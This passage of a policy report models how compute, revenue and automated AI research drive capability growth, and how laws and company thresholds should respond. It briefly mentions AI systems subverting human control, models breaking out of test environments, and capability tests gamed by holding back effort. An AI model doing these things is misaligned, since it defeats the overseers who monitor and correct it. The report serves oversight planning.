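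Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share the same training methods but differ in training compute, which ranged roughly ten-thousandfold across the models tested. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the within-family variation in time horizon, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute. But the test used only two families, time horizons levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and the Qwen time horizons were estimated from benchmark scores.

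One forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and then slows. AI systems would then reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% reliability about seven years later than the trend suggests.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more, because more of the growth they need comes after it. Suppose the growth rate of compute, measured on a log scale, halves two years from now. A milestone three years away on the old trend will then need one more year of growth at the old rate, which will take two years at the new one, so it will arrive a year late. A milestone eight years away on the old trend will arrive six years late.

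A temporary surge in compute also has a lasting effect in this model. If a developer doubles its research compute in one jump and then returns to its old growth rate, it reaches every later milestone about seven months sooner. If its growth rate rises permanently, the time saved keeps increasing.

The close link between compute and time horizon already looks doubtful. The time horizon's doubling time fell to about four months in 2024. With *c* close to 1, that would require research compute to grow about eightfold a year. But OpenAI's data-centre power capacity grew only about threefold a year in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the company's total computing power grew about fourfold a year. Something other than the amount of compute, such as better training methods, probably accounts for the difference.

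The model also rules out a self-sustaining software loop because it assumes that only experimental compute improves algorithms. Under that assumption, a million AI researchers would add nothing without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues call this assumption contestable. Their seven-year delay applies only if compute is the bottleneck, and only until a software loop begins.

### Where cheaper models catch up

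Slower growth in frontier compute would not stop other developers from catching up on some tasks. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a frontier developer whose spending grows exponentially with a developer on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The gap between them eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score, but never closes on many measures without one, including time horizon.

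Under a widely used scaling law, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much effective compute. At the frontier, training compute grows about 4-fold a year and algorithms improve about 3-fold, so effective compute grows 12-fold and the error rate halves every 1.8 years. On a fixed budget, better chips and algorithms together increase effective compute about 4-fold a year, so halving the error rate takes 3.2 years. If a frontier model and a fixed-budget model both start with an error rate of 20%, after ten years the frontier model scores 99.6% and the fixed-budget model 97.7%.

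The scores are now less than two points apart, but the cheaper model makes five times as many errors. In a job with 100 essential steps, each as hard as one test question, the frontier model would succeed about 65% of the time and the cheaper one 9%.

How much frontier compute matters therefore depends on the kind of danger. If a fixed level of skill is enough to cause harm, cheap models will eventually reach it no matter what the leading companies spend. If the danger comes from models carrying out long operations on their own, the richest developers keep their lead, and lasting growth in their compute is a better warning sign.

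### From revenue to capability

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, began using revenue to forecast capability directly. The group is trying to predict when a developer will have an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The group compared the leading developer's annualised revenue with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts AI models on one scale using their results on many benchmarks. Revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points:

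revenue = present revenue × 10^(points gained / 15)

The index stood at 161 and was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters guess what the leading developer's revenue will be when it first has an automated coder, then calculate how many points the index must gain for revenue to reach that level. Because revenue depends on the index instead of the date, their forecast can include a slowdown in data-centre building or a speed-up from AI research.

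If they guess $1 trillion a year, Anthropic's October run rate of $81 billion would have to grow 12.3-fold, which corresponds to 15 × log₁₀(12.3), or 16.4 points. At 15 points a year, an automated coder would arrive in about 13 months, in late 2027.

The forecasters assume revenue will grow 5 to 7 times a year, although Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years. They expect the tenfold pace to slow soon. They also say the method leaves out other sources of growth, such as giving customers a larger share of compute and earning a higher margin on it.

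Anthropic's accounts show why margins matter. Revenue grew 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the cost of serving customers grew only 2.3-fold, according to Tom's Hardware. After those costs, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 12 cents. Revenue per dollar of serving costs rose sixfold. Another sixfold rise would require Anthropic to keep about 98 cents of each dollar, which would be hard while rivals are cutting prices.

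This table shows how many months revenue would take to grow from $81 billion to different levels. The slowest rate is about how fast the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has grown since August.

| Revenue at which coding is automated | Tenfold growth a year | Sixfold | 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | 7 months | 9 months | 17 months |
| $1 trillion | 13 months | 17 months | 33 months |
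| $3 trillion | 19 months | 24 months | 47 months |

The guess about revenue matters as much as the growth rate, and no past case exists to base it on. The last column may also be misleading. If revenue growth slows because customers already have the AI they want, models can keep improving at the same pace, and the automated coder may arrive long before revenue reaches the chosen level.

The AI Futures Project also doubts that revenue must rise exponentially with the index, and gives more weight to a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. One of its forecasters found that revenue, time horizons and programmer speed-up all gave about the same date. But he chose the inputs by judgement, and the group concedes that its existing views may have influenced such choices, so this agreement is only modest support.

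### Growth without danger, and danger without growth

Revenue can grow without any new danger when more firms adopt existing models. If every developer stopped training new models tomorrow, sales would probably keep rising for a while.

Revenue growth can also slow while capability keeps improving. If the AI Futures formula held exactly, the fall in combined revenue growth from 7.5 times a year to about 2.5 times would mean progress on the capabilities index had slowed from 13 points a year to 6. Such a slowdown is hard to believe, given that Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September and thezvi considered it clearly the best model available.

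Anthropic's compute spending is more useful to a safety planner because it can be broken down by use. The figures in this table are from Tom's Hardware, and some are estimates.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14 |
| All compute | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8 |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3 |
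| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 5.4 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9 |

Serving paying customers took less than a third of the 2026 compute bill, and serving all users, including free ones, took about a third. Spending on research compute, which is the most likely to produce more capable models, grew about fivefold. Revenue growth therefore greatly overstated growth in research compute, while growth in total compute slightly understated it.

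Capability can also grow when revenue and compute are flat. At the recent pace, better algorithms alone would make the same chips about three times as productive after a year. The model by Whitfill and colleagues implies that such progress would fade gradually if researchers' compute for experiments stopped growing. If algorithms had been improving 3.5-fold a year and β were 1, they would still improve 2.25-fold in the first year of flat compute and 1.6-fold in the second.

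Internal use is even harder for outsiders to notice. A developer can use its best model to do research without selling it, and can run it on chips that previously served customers. Revenue might then fall and total compute stay the same while research speeds up. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic treats its computing as a single shared resource and doesn't publish how it divides it.

### Indicators that would tell these cases apart

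Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for following AI's role in AI research. Three of them would help most in interpreting growth in revenue and compute. The simplest is the capital share of research spending:

capital share = compute costs for research / total research spending × 100

The capital share of total research spending (staff, compute and everything else) should rise if AI systems replace human work. Suppose a developer spends $6 billion on research compute and $4 billion on staff, a capital share of 60%. If it replaces $2 billion of staff costs with $1 billion of compute for AI agents, the share rises to 78%. But if it keeps all its staff and spends another $4 billion on a larger training run, the share also rises, to 71%. Higher chip prices or wasted compute would raise it too.

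A breakdown of compute by use would help separate these cases. Chan and colleagues want developers to count the compute they use for training, experiments, serving customers and internal inference. Internal inference means running finished models for the company's own staff and research agents. If compute for internal inference grows much faster than compute for serving customers, AI is probably doing more of the research.

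The remaining indicator is the speed of research. One measure is how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach a given test score. Surveys and experiments can also estimate how much faster researchers work with AI. The table shows how the indicators should move in each case.

| What is happening | Revenue | Capital share of research | Internal inference relative to serving customers | Speed of research |
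|---|---|---|---|---|
| More customers adopt existing models | Rises | Little change | Falls | Little change |
| The developer trains larger models | Rises later, if at all | Rises | Little change | Little change |
| AI does more of the research | May not change | Rises | Rises | Rises, unless something else holds it back |

Developers regard the breakdown of their compute as highly sensitive, so Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting. They also caution that many of the metrics lag because they measure automation that has already happened. One task that only people can do could also keep holding back research. If AI learned that task, progress might speed up dramatically while the metrics barely changed.

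### What the indicators show now

Anthropic's capital share has probably changed little. Its research and development costs rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and the compute for training, research and internal use rose 4.9-fold. Both figures are rough, so the share could have risen or fallen by about a tenth. The accounts CNN Chile reports imply that compute went from about 56% of company-wide operating expenses in the first nine months of 2025 to 55% a year later.

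A flat capital share doesn't rule out automation. Research compute grew much faster than Anthropic's workforce, which Financial Express reports grew about 2.7-fold in the year to September, so each employee had more compute to work with. But pay may have risen too, especially pay in stock, which would keep the capital share down even as machines did more of the work.

Training, research and internal use rose from roughly half to at least two thirds of Anthropic's compute spending. This could mean larger training runs, more experiments or more work by AI agents. Outsiders can't tell which without a separate figure for internal inference.

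Measures of coding show a much larger change. Claude wrote 90% of contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Mint. Research didn't necessarily become 45 times faster, because an engineer who can produce code easily may write a lot that adds little.

Direct estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers range widely. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 said on average that AI made their coding four times as fast. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them most were less likely to take part. Staff at an AI company probably overestimate the speed-up.

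The AI Futures Project's preferred method shows how much this disagreement matters. One forecaster assumes that AI now makes coding twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. It would take 45 months if the present speed-up were 1.04, and 13 months if it were 4.

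Even a large speed-up in coding has a limited effect on the pace of research. If coding takes half of a team's time and becomes four times as fast, the same work takes 62.5% as long as before (0.5 + 0.5/4), so the team works 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double its pace. Waiting for chips to run experiments would reduce the gain further.

Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI, the kind of change that would meet the threshold in its safety policy. That finding is compatible with both large gains in coding and a smaller acceleration in progress. Outsiders can't check the company's judgement of its own progress without the compute and research data that developers keep private.

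### Whether the loop could sustain itself

Anthropic is counting on a stronger feedback loop of AI improving AI than current measurements show. thezvi interprets its prospectus as saying that this loop is the core business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. The main question is whether AI researchers could keep speeding up progress with a fixed number of chips.

If they could, each improvement in algorithms would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who would find the next improvement sooner. Suppose first that research depends only on labour and AI labour grows in proportion to *A*. Replacing E^λ with A^λ in the second equation above makes the growth rate of *A* proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth keeps accelerating if λ/β is greater than 1 and slows if it is less than 1.

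The test is harder to pass if research also needs compute for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues sketch a version of their model in which progress depends on both labour and compute, and labour has a weight α between 0 and 1. If AI does all the labour and the number of chips is fixed, progress accelerates only if λ/β is greater than 1/α.

Past growth gives some idea of λ/β. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year. Suppose, for illustration, that over the same period the number of researchers doubled and experimental compute quadrupled each year.

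| What research depends on | Implied λ/β | λ/β needed | Result with a fixed number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers only | 1.8 | More than 1 | Progress keeps accelerating |
| Researchers and compute equally | 1.2 | More than 2 | Progress fades |
| Compute only | 0.9 | No value is enough | AI labour adds nothing |

The same history can therefore support either conclusion. Chan and colleagues describe a similar split in the literature. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explored how software progress alone could lead to ever faster progress, while Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that automating AI research on its own probably would not speed up progress. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu argued that labour and compute are complements in frontier experiments, so more of one is of limited use without more of the other. Anson Ho and Whitfill found problems with the data and models used to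 study the question.

The AI Futures Project takes the possibility of a rapid acceleration seriously, but in August it lowered its estimate of the chance of a very fast one. In its earlier forecasting model, developers benefited from better algorithms immediately, but in practice they must first use them to train a new AI model.

A loop that is too weak to sustain itself could still make lasting compute growth much more dangerous. Suppose, in the table's middle case, that AI does all the research labour and chips keep quadrupling every year. The added chips would run both more experiments and more AI researchers. In the long run, algorithms would improve more than three times as fast on a log scale as they do now, and progress would slow again only if compute growth did.

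## How long growth must last before someone acts

Almost no rule now in force depends on how long growth has lasted. The laws apply once a model or a company passes a fixed size, however quickly it got there. OpenAI and Anthropic have each set a threshold for the speed of AI progress, but neither company's threshold nor any of the laws below is based on the growth rate of revenue or compute.

### Laws that apply at a fixed size

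Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and must test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Growth doesn't have to last for any set period, because a single model can trigger these duties. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed would reach the threshold in about three days.

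A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many notable models would be trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. The first in its data was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. If recent trends continued, there would be about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, though the 2030 figure could range from 61 to 528 depending on investment and the number of developers. To keep the threshold at the same fraction of the largest training run, regulators would have to raise it 4.6-fold every year.

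Better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold. If they cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year, a developer can match a model trained with 10^25 operations three years later with about 4 × 10^23. Regulators therefore have to choose between raising the threshold to keep the number of covered models manageable and lowering it to keep covering the same abilities.

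California's SB 53 combines a compute test with a revenue test. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and puts heavier duties on those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same design, and Illinois also uses a revenue test. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, notes that the California and New York laws require developers to publish safety frameworks that cover models used in-house. Neither law requires them to disclose how far they have automated their research.

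A test based on calendar-year revenue can be slow to cover a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024, and its revenue since the start of 2025 passed $500 million some time in April. If California's law had already been in force, Anthropic would have counted as a smaller developer until January 2026, when its revenue run rate was $9 billion.

### Company rules that respond to acceleration

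Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk, has a threshold for a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In February, Anthropic (2026) described this as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April it clarified that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities, so doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to meet the threshold.

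Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in force since July. It applies when Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and when it is plausible that the cause is automated research rather than more compute or some other input. "Sustained" describes the earlier rate, so on this summary the doubled rate need not last any particular number of months, and Anthropic can act on a forecast alone.

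Whether progress meets a twofold test depends heavily on which earlier rate it is compared with. Ho and colleagues found that in April 2024, when AI still did little of the research, capability began to rise 1.95 times as fast as before. Measured against the earlier, slower rate, progress would have almost met the test two years early. Using the fastest earlier rate avoids this.

In the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the highest level for AI self-improvement, "Critical", if it amounts to a superhuman AI researcher or if it speeds up progress enough. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique of the framework, summarises the speed test as "5× generational acceleration sustained for several months". This means OpenAI would have to produce each new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The framework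 doesn't define how many months "several" is.

The critique argues that about three years of progress could accumulate before OpenAI's speed test is met. At five times the old pace, that would take about seven months. If the test's "several months" means three, fifteen months of progress would accumulate.

It is also unclear what OpenAI would do next. The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework had not yet specified responses to the Critical level, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

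| Rule | What it measures | Threshold | Look-back period |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Compute used to train a model | 10^25 operations | None |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Training compute and company revenue | 10^26 operations; $500 million for the heavier duties | Preceding calendar year, for revenue |
| Anthropic's policy | Pace of progress in AI capabilities | Twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | None stated |
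| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Time needed for a new generation of models | A fifth of the time in 2024 | "Several months" |

### Judging whether a company has reached its threshold

Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how hard it is to tell when a growth rate has passed a threshold. In a public document in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true figure as plausible.

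METR then examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thought the company had already met that threshold. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

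A speed threshold is incomplete unless it also states how sure the company must be that growth has crossed it. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Those figures imply a roughly 40% chance that the true ratio is above two. A company that acts when it can no longer rule out a doubling would already have acted, while one that waits until the whole interval is above two may wait a long time.

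The public learned of this acceleration about thirteen months after it began. Even then, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). By the time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). These measures take months to build, so work on them has to start well before anyone is sure about the doubling.

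### What a period of waiting costs

This table shows the factor by which a quantity grows while a planner waits.

| Months waited | 4-month doubling time | 7-month doubling time | 9-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.35 | 1.26 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 8 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 24 | 64 | 11 | 6.3 |

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue doubled about every four months up to August 2026, and new computing capacity has doubled about every nine months since 2024. At those rates, revenue grows eightfold and new capacity 2.5-fold during a year spent confirming the trend.

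Confirming the trend takes time, and then companies have to publish their accounts and governments or managers have to respond. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, about a year before it takes effect. Over that period, in the first ten months of 2026, the two companies' combined run rate more than quadrupled.

Developers also have to decide how long to wait between tests of their models. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set an interval of three months. The company lengthened it to six months in October 2024 because rushed tests were of lower quality. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, it rises 1.9-fold in three months and 3.5-fold in six.

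The first policy also called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give warning while models were still well short of the danger. Anthropic later admitted that it couldn't predict such buffers with confidence. Even if it could, a sixfold buffer would last less than nine months at 12-fold annual growth.

### When a response is worth its cost

A planner who can't be certain can still compare the two possible errors. All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose there is a 20% chance at the start that a burst of growth is lasting. If it is lasting, each further quarter has a 0.9 chance of showing fast growth, and if it is temporary, the chance is 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the chance *p* that growth is lasting rises after one fast quarter to

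0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*))

With *p* at 0.2, this is 0.18 / 0.58, or 31%. Acting is better than not acting when

*p* × loss avoided > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

The most that a response may cost, as a share of the loss it would avoid, is therefore *p* / (1 − *p*).

| Further fast quarters | Chance that growth is lasting | Highest worthwhile cost per $1 of loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
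| 0 | 20% | $0.25 |
| 1 | 31% | $0.45 |
| 2 | 45% | $0.81 |
| 3 | 59% | $1.46 |
| 4 | 72% | $2.62 |

At the start, a response is worthwhile if the loss from a false alarm would be at most a quarter of the loss avoided. After four fast quarters, that limit rises to about 2.6 times the loss avoided. One slow quarter is stronger evidence than one fast quarter, and a slow quarter after those four would lower the chance that the growth is lasting from 72% to 34%.

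The example assumes that each quarter is independent evidence, which is doubtful for a company whose new customers stay. Suppose that even in a temporary surge, one fast quarter makes the next more likely, so that the probability of a fast quarter rises from 0.5 to 0.7 after the first. Four fast quarters then raise the probability that the growth is lasting to only 49%.

The inequality also leaves out a third choice, which is to wait a year and act only if growth proves lasting. If waiting would lose half the benefit, acting now at a 20% chance is worthwhile only if a false alarm would cost less than 12.5 cents per dollar of loss avoided, half the earlier limit. If waiting would lose only a tenth of the benefit, the limit is 2.5 cents. (This assumes that a year settles the question. It often won't, which makes acting now somewhat more attractive.)

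It therefore makes sense for planners to start with responses that are cheap or slow to prepare. They can postpone a costly response if it would work almost at once.

### Disclosure first, restrictions later

Disclosure and monitoring should come first because they impose little burden and provide evidence for later decisions. The confidential reports to governments that Chan and colleagues propose would also cover how often companies rely on AI for high-stakes research decisions and how often AI systems subvert human control. The reports might give only industry-wide totals. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* also supports legally requiring developers to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up AI development.

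Governments also need to hire testers, improve security and write emergency plans early, since none of these can be ready in a few weeks. IFP proposes giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year and increasing its staff to 184. At their October run rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in that much in less than six hours. With a 20% chance that growth is lasting, a year of that budget is worthwhile if it would then avoid a loss of more than $336 million, even if all the money would be wasted if growth proved temporary.

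Costly restrictions, such as delaying a training run or forbidding a developer to use its best model for research, can take effect within days, so less is lost by waiting for two to four quarters of evidence. But if there is direct evidence of danger, such as a model breaking out of its test environment or showing that it can help build a weapon, the developer should restrict the model immediately, regardless of revenue growth. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work, without waiting for any growth figure.

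### The Institute for Progress proposal

IFP has published the most detailed plan for a response that depends on a threshold. IFP wrote it in reply to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to build the means to "pace" automated AI research. IFP found "pace" vague and turned it into an if-then rule.

First, the government and developers would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a developer crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute to other work, such as serving customers, building new applications, making AI research safer, or preparing society for new AI abilities. The developer would keep its chips and could keep growing, so responding to a false alarm this way would do much less damage than a shutdown.

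IFP wants CAISI to draft the thresholds in consultation with developers, chip makers and independent testers, as part of guidelines that also cover how much human oversight automated research needs and how to move resources without ruining the companies. IFP says current automation does not yet justify using such a plan. It wants the plan ready because a sudden acceleration would leave no time to write one, and because frightened politicians might otherwise choose a cruder measure, such as a ban on new data centres.

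IFP judges early measures by five criteria. Measures should target only serious and irreversible harm, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and be cheap or useful even if automated research proves harmless. They should also not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that others could easily misuse. The third criterion leads to the same early steps as the invented example, because acting on a false alarm does almost no harm if the measure is useful anyway.

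The main gap in IFP's proposal is that it contains no numbers. It leaves open whether a threshold should depend on the speed of research, the kind of capability or something else, and sets no look-back period. CAISI would have to settle these questions, which Anthropic and METR found very difficult.

Two bills that IFP describes would provide some of the information. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report regularly and confidentially on catastrophic risks from models they use in-house, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require reports on internal models with a demonstrated ability to materially accelerate AI research. This requirement is closer to a speed test than anything in current law, but it covers what one model can do rather than how fast the company is progressing.

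### Calls to pace development

In a 12 September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). He proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company with the same access as employees, joint action by democratic governments and industry to govern the pace, and coordination with China while keeping export controls. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

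In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) named five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems improving AI, and a link between progress and safeguards. Under the last principle, a government could block the training or use of a model whose capabilities passed set limits before safeguards had improved to match (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026).

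The speed limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to help build the next one. It would apply to every such model, so it needs no look-back period. The wait lengthens the development cycle proportionally more when models arrive faster. If a developer produces a new model every two years, a 90-day wait adds about 12% to the cycle. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, roughly six weeks apart. If work on each model couldn't start without help from the previous one, a 60-day wait would make that cycle 2.4 times as long, and a 90-day wait 3.1 times. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait.

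Anthropic's commitment is weaker. InfoCom reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait, which on the same assumptions would lengthen a six-week cycle by a third. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (The National, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by then.

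OpenAI suggests a series of capability thresholds. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards are sufficient before going beyond each one. To measure capability, OpenAI favours perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text (lower is better), together with other tests. To pass the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor their models.

A series of fixed compute thresholds can make safety reviews more frequent when growth speeds up, without anyone having to prove that growth has changed. Suppose regulators require a review at 10^27, 10^28 and 10^29 operations. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, developers reach a new threshold about every 17 months. If it grows twelvefold a year, they reach one about every 11 months.

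### Objections and replies

Developers can stay below a threshold without becoming any safer. If customers pay a developer $600 million a year through a cloud partner that keeps 20%, the developer is above California's revenue threshold if it books the full amount (gross), but below it if it books only the $480 million it keeps (net). A developer could also game capability tests by holding back its best efforts. Speed tests usually rely on the developer's own judgement, and the critique of OpenAI's framework found that self-improvement was the only tracked category without outside evaluators in the safety documentation for GPT-5.5.

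Fast growth makes some of these tricks less useful. If a company's sales triple every year, hiding a fifth of them delays the date its reported sales reach $500 million by about ten weeks. A test based on calendar years can stretch that delay to a full year, so a rolling twelve-month total, updated every quarter, would be harder to exploit. Outside evaluators can reduce self-serving judgements about speed, as METR did at Anthropic, but they help the public less if the company can redact most of their evidence.

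Revenue tests can also penalise useful adoption. A developer that sells an existing model to more hospitals may pass $500 million without creating any new danger. This matters less than it seems in California, because a company must first develop a model above the compute threshold, and passing the revenue threshold then mainly adds duties to publish and assess, with no limit on sales. Even so, a test based on research compute would be better once developers report it. IFP's plan would move resources to wider adoption, among other purposes, rather than count adoption against a company.

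The most serious objection is that rules may come too late. The critique of OpenAI's framework proposes to replace the fivefold speed test with an independently measured level and halt development when METR's time horizon reaches two months. Others would not wait for any threshold. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said that slowing down was not enough and that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A permanent ban removes the delay but does the full harm of a false alarm if the danger isn't real. With a 20% chance of danger, a ban would be worthwhile only if the harm it would prevent were more than four times the harm of a false alarm. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build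 powerful AI first.

Legislators can avoid much of the delay by passing rules in advance that take effect only if certain conditions are met. A late rule can still help, because each new generation of models is much larger than the last. If the record training run grows fivefold a year, the next record run uses about four times as much compute as all the earlier yearly records combined. But no later rule can recover a model that someone has already stolen or published, so strong security shouldn't wait for confirmation that the growth will last.

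### How long to watch each indicator

No law or company policy sets look-back periods for every indicator, so the periods in this table are inferences. The last column gives the basis for each.

| Indicator | Look-back period | What a rise would justify | Basis for the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct test of a dangerous ability | None | Immediate restrictions on that model | One clear result can be enough |
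| Scores on capability benchmarks | One quarter | Closer monitoring and outside review | Detection took about three months in the simulations by Ho and colleagues, with many false alarms |
| Run rate and short-term compute spending | One quarter | Questions to the company, more frequent reports | These figures appear quickly but one busy month can distort them |
| Recognised revenue and compute expense by use | Four quarters | Costly preparation, and restrictions if capability is also speeding up | With 12 quarters of data, a doubling of the growth factor takes about three quarters to confirm if shocks fade |
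| World compute, record training runs and national statistics | Several years | Changes to long-term budgets and fixed thresholds | The trend that OpenAI described in 2018 lasted about five years and then ended |

The one-quarter periods are short because they lead only to responses that do little harm if growth then fades, such as a planner asking a developer for more data. One quarter is too short a period for imposing restrictions, because false alarms are so common.

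Waiting four quarters before acting is a compromise. A full year of data keeps a summer lull or a strong fourth quarter from being mistaken for a change of trend, but a quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in that time. A planner who sees revenue, research compute and benchmark scores all speed up within two quarters has good reason to act before the year is over, because a single error is less likely to affect all three measures than just one.

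Data covering several years take too long to collect to warn of danger in time. They are more useful for deciding how many testers to fund over the next decade, or how often to revise a threshold such as the EU's.
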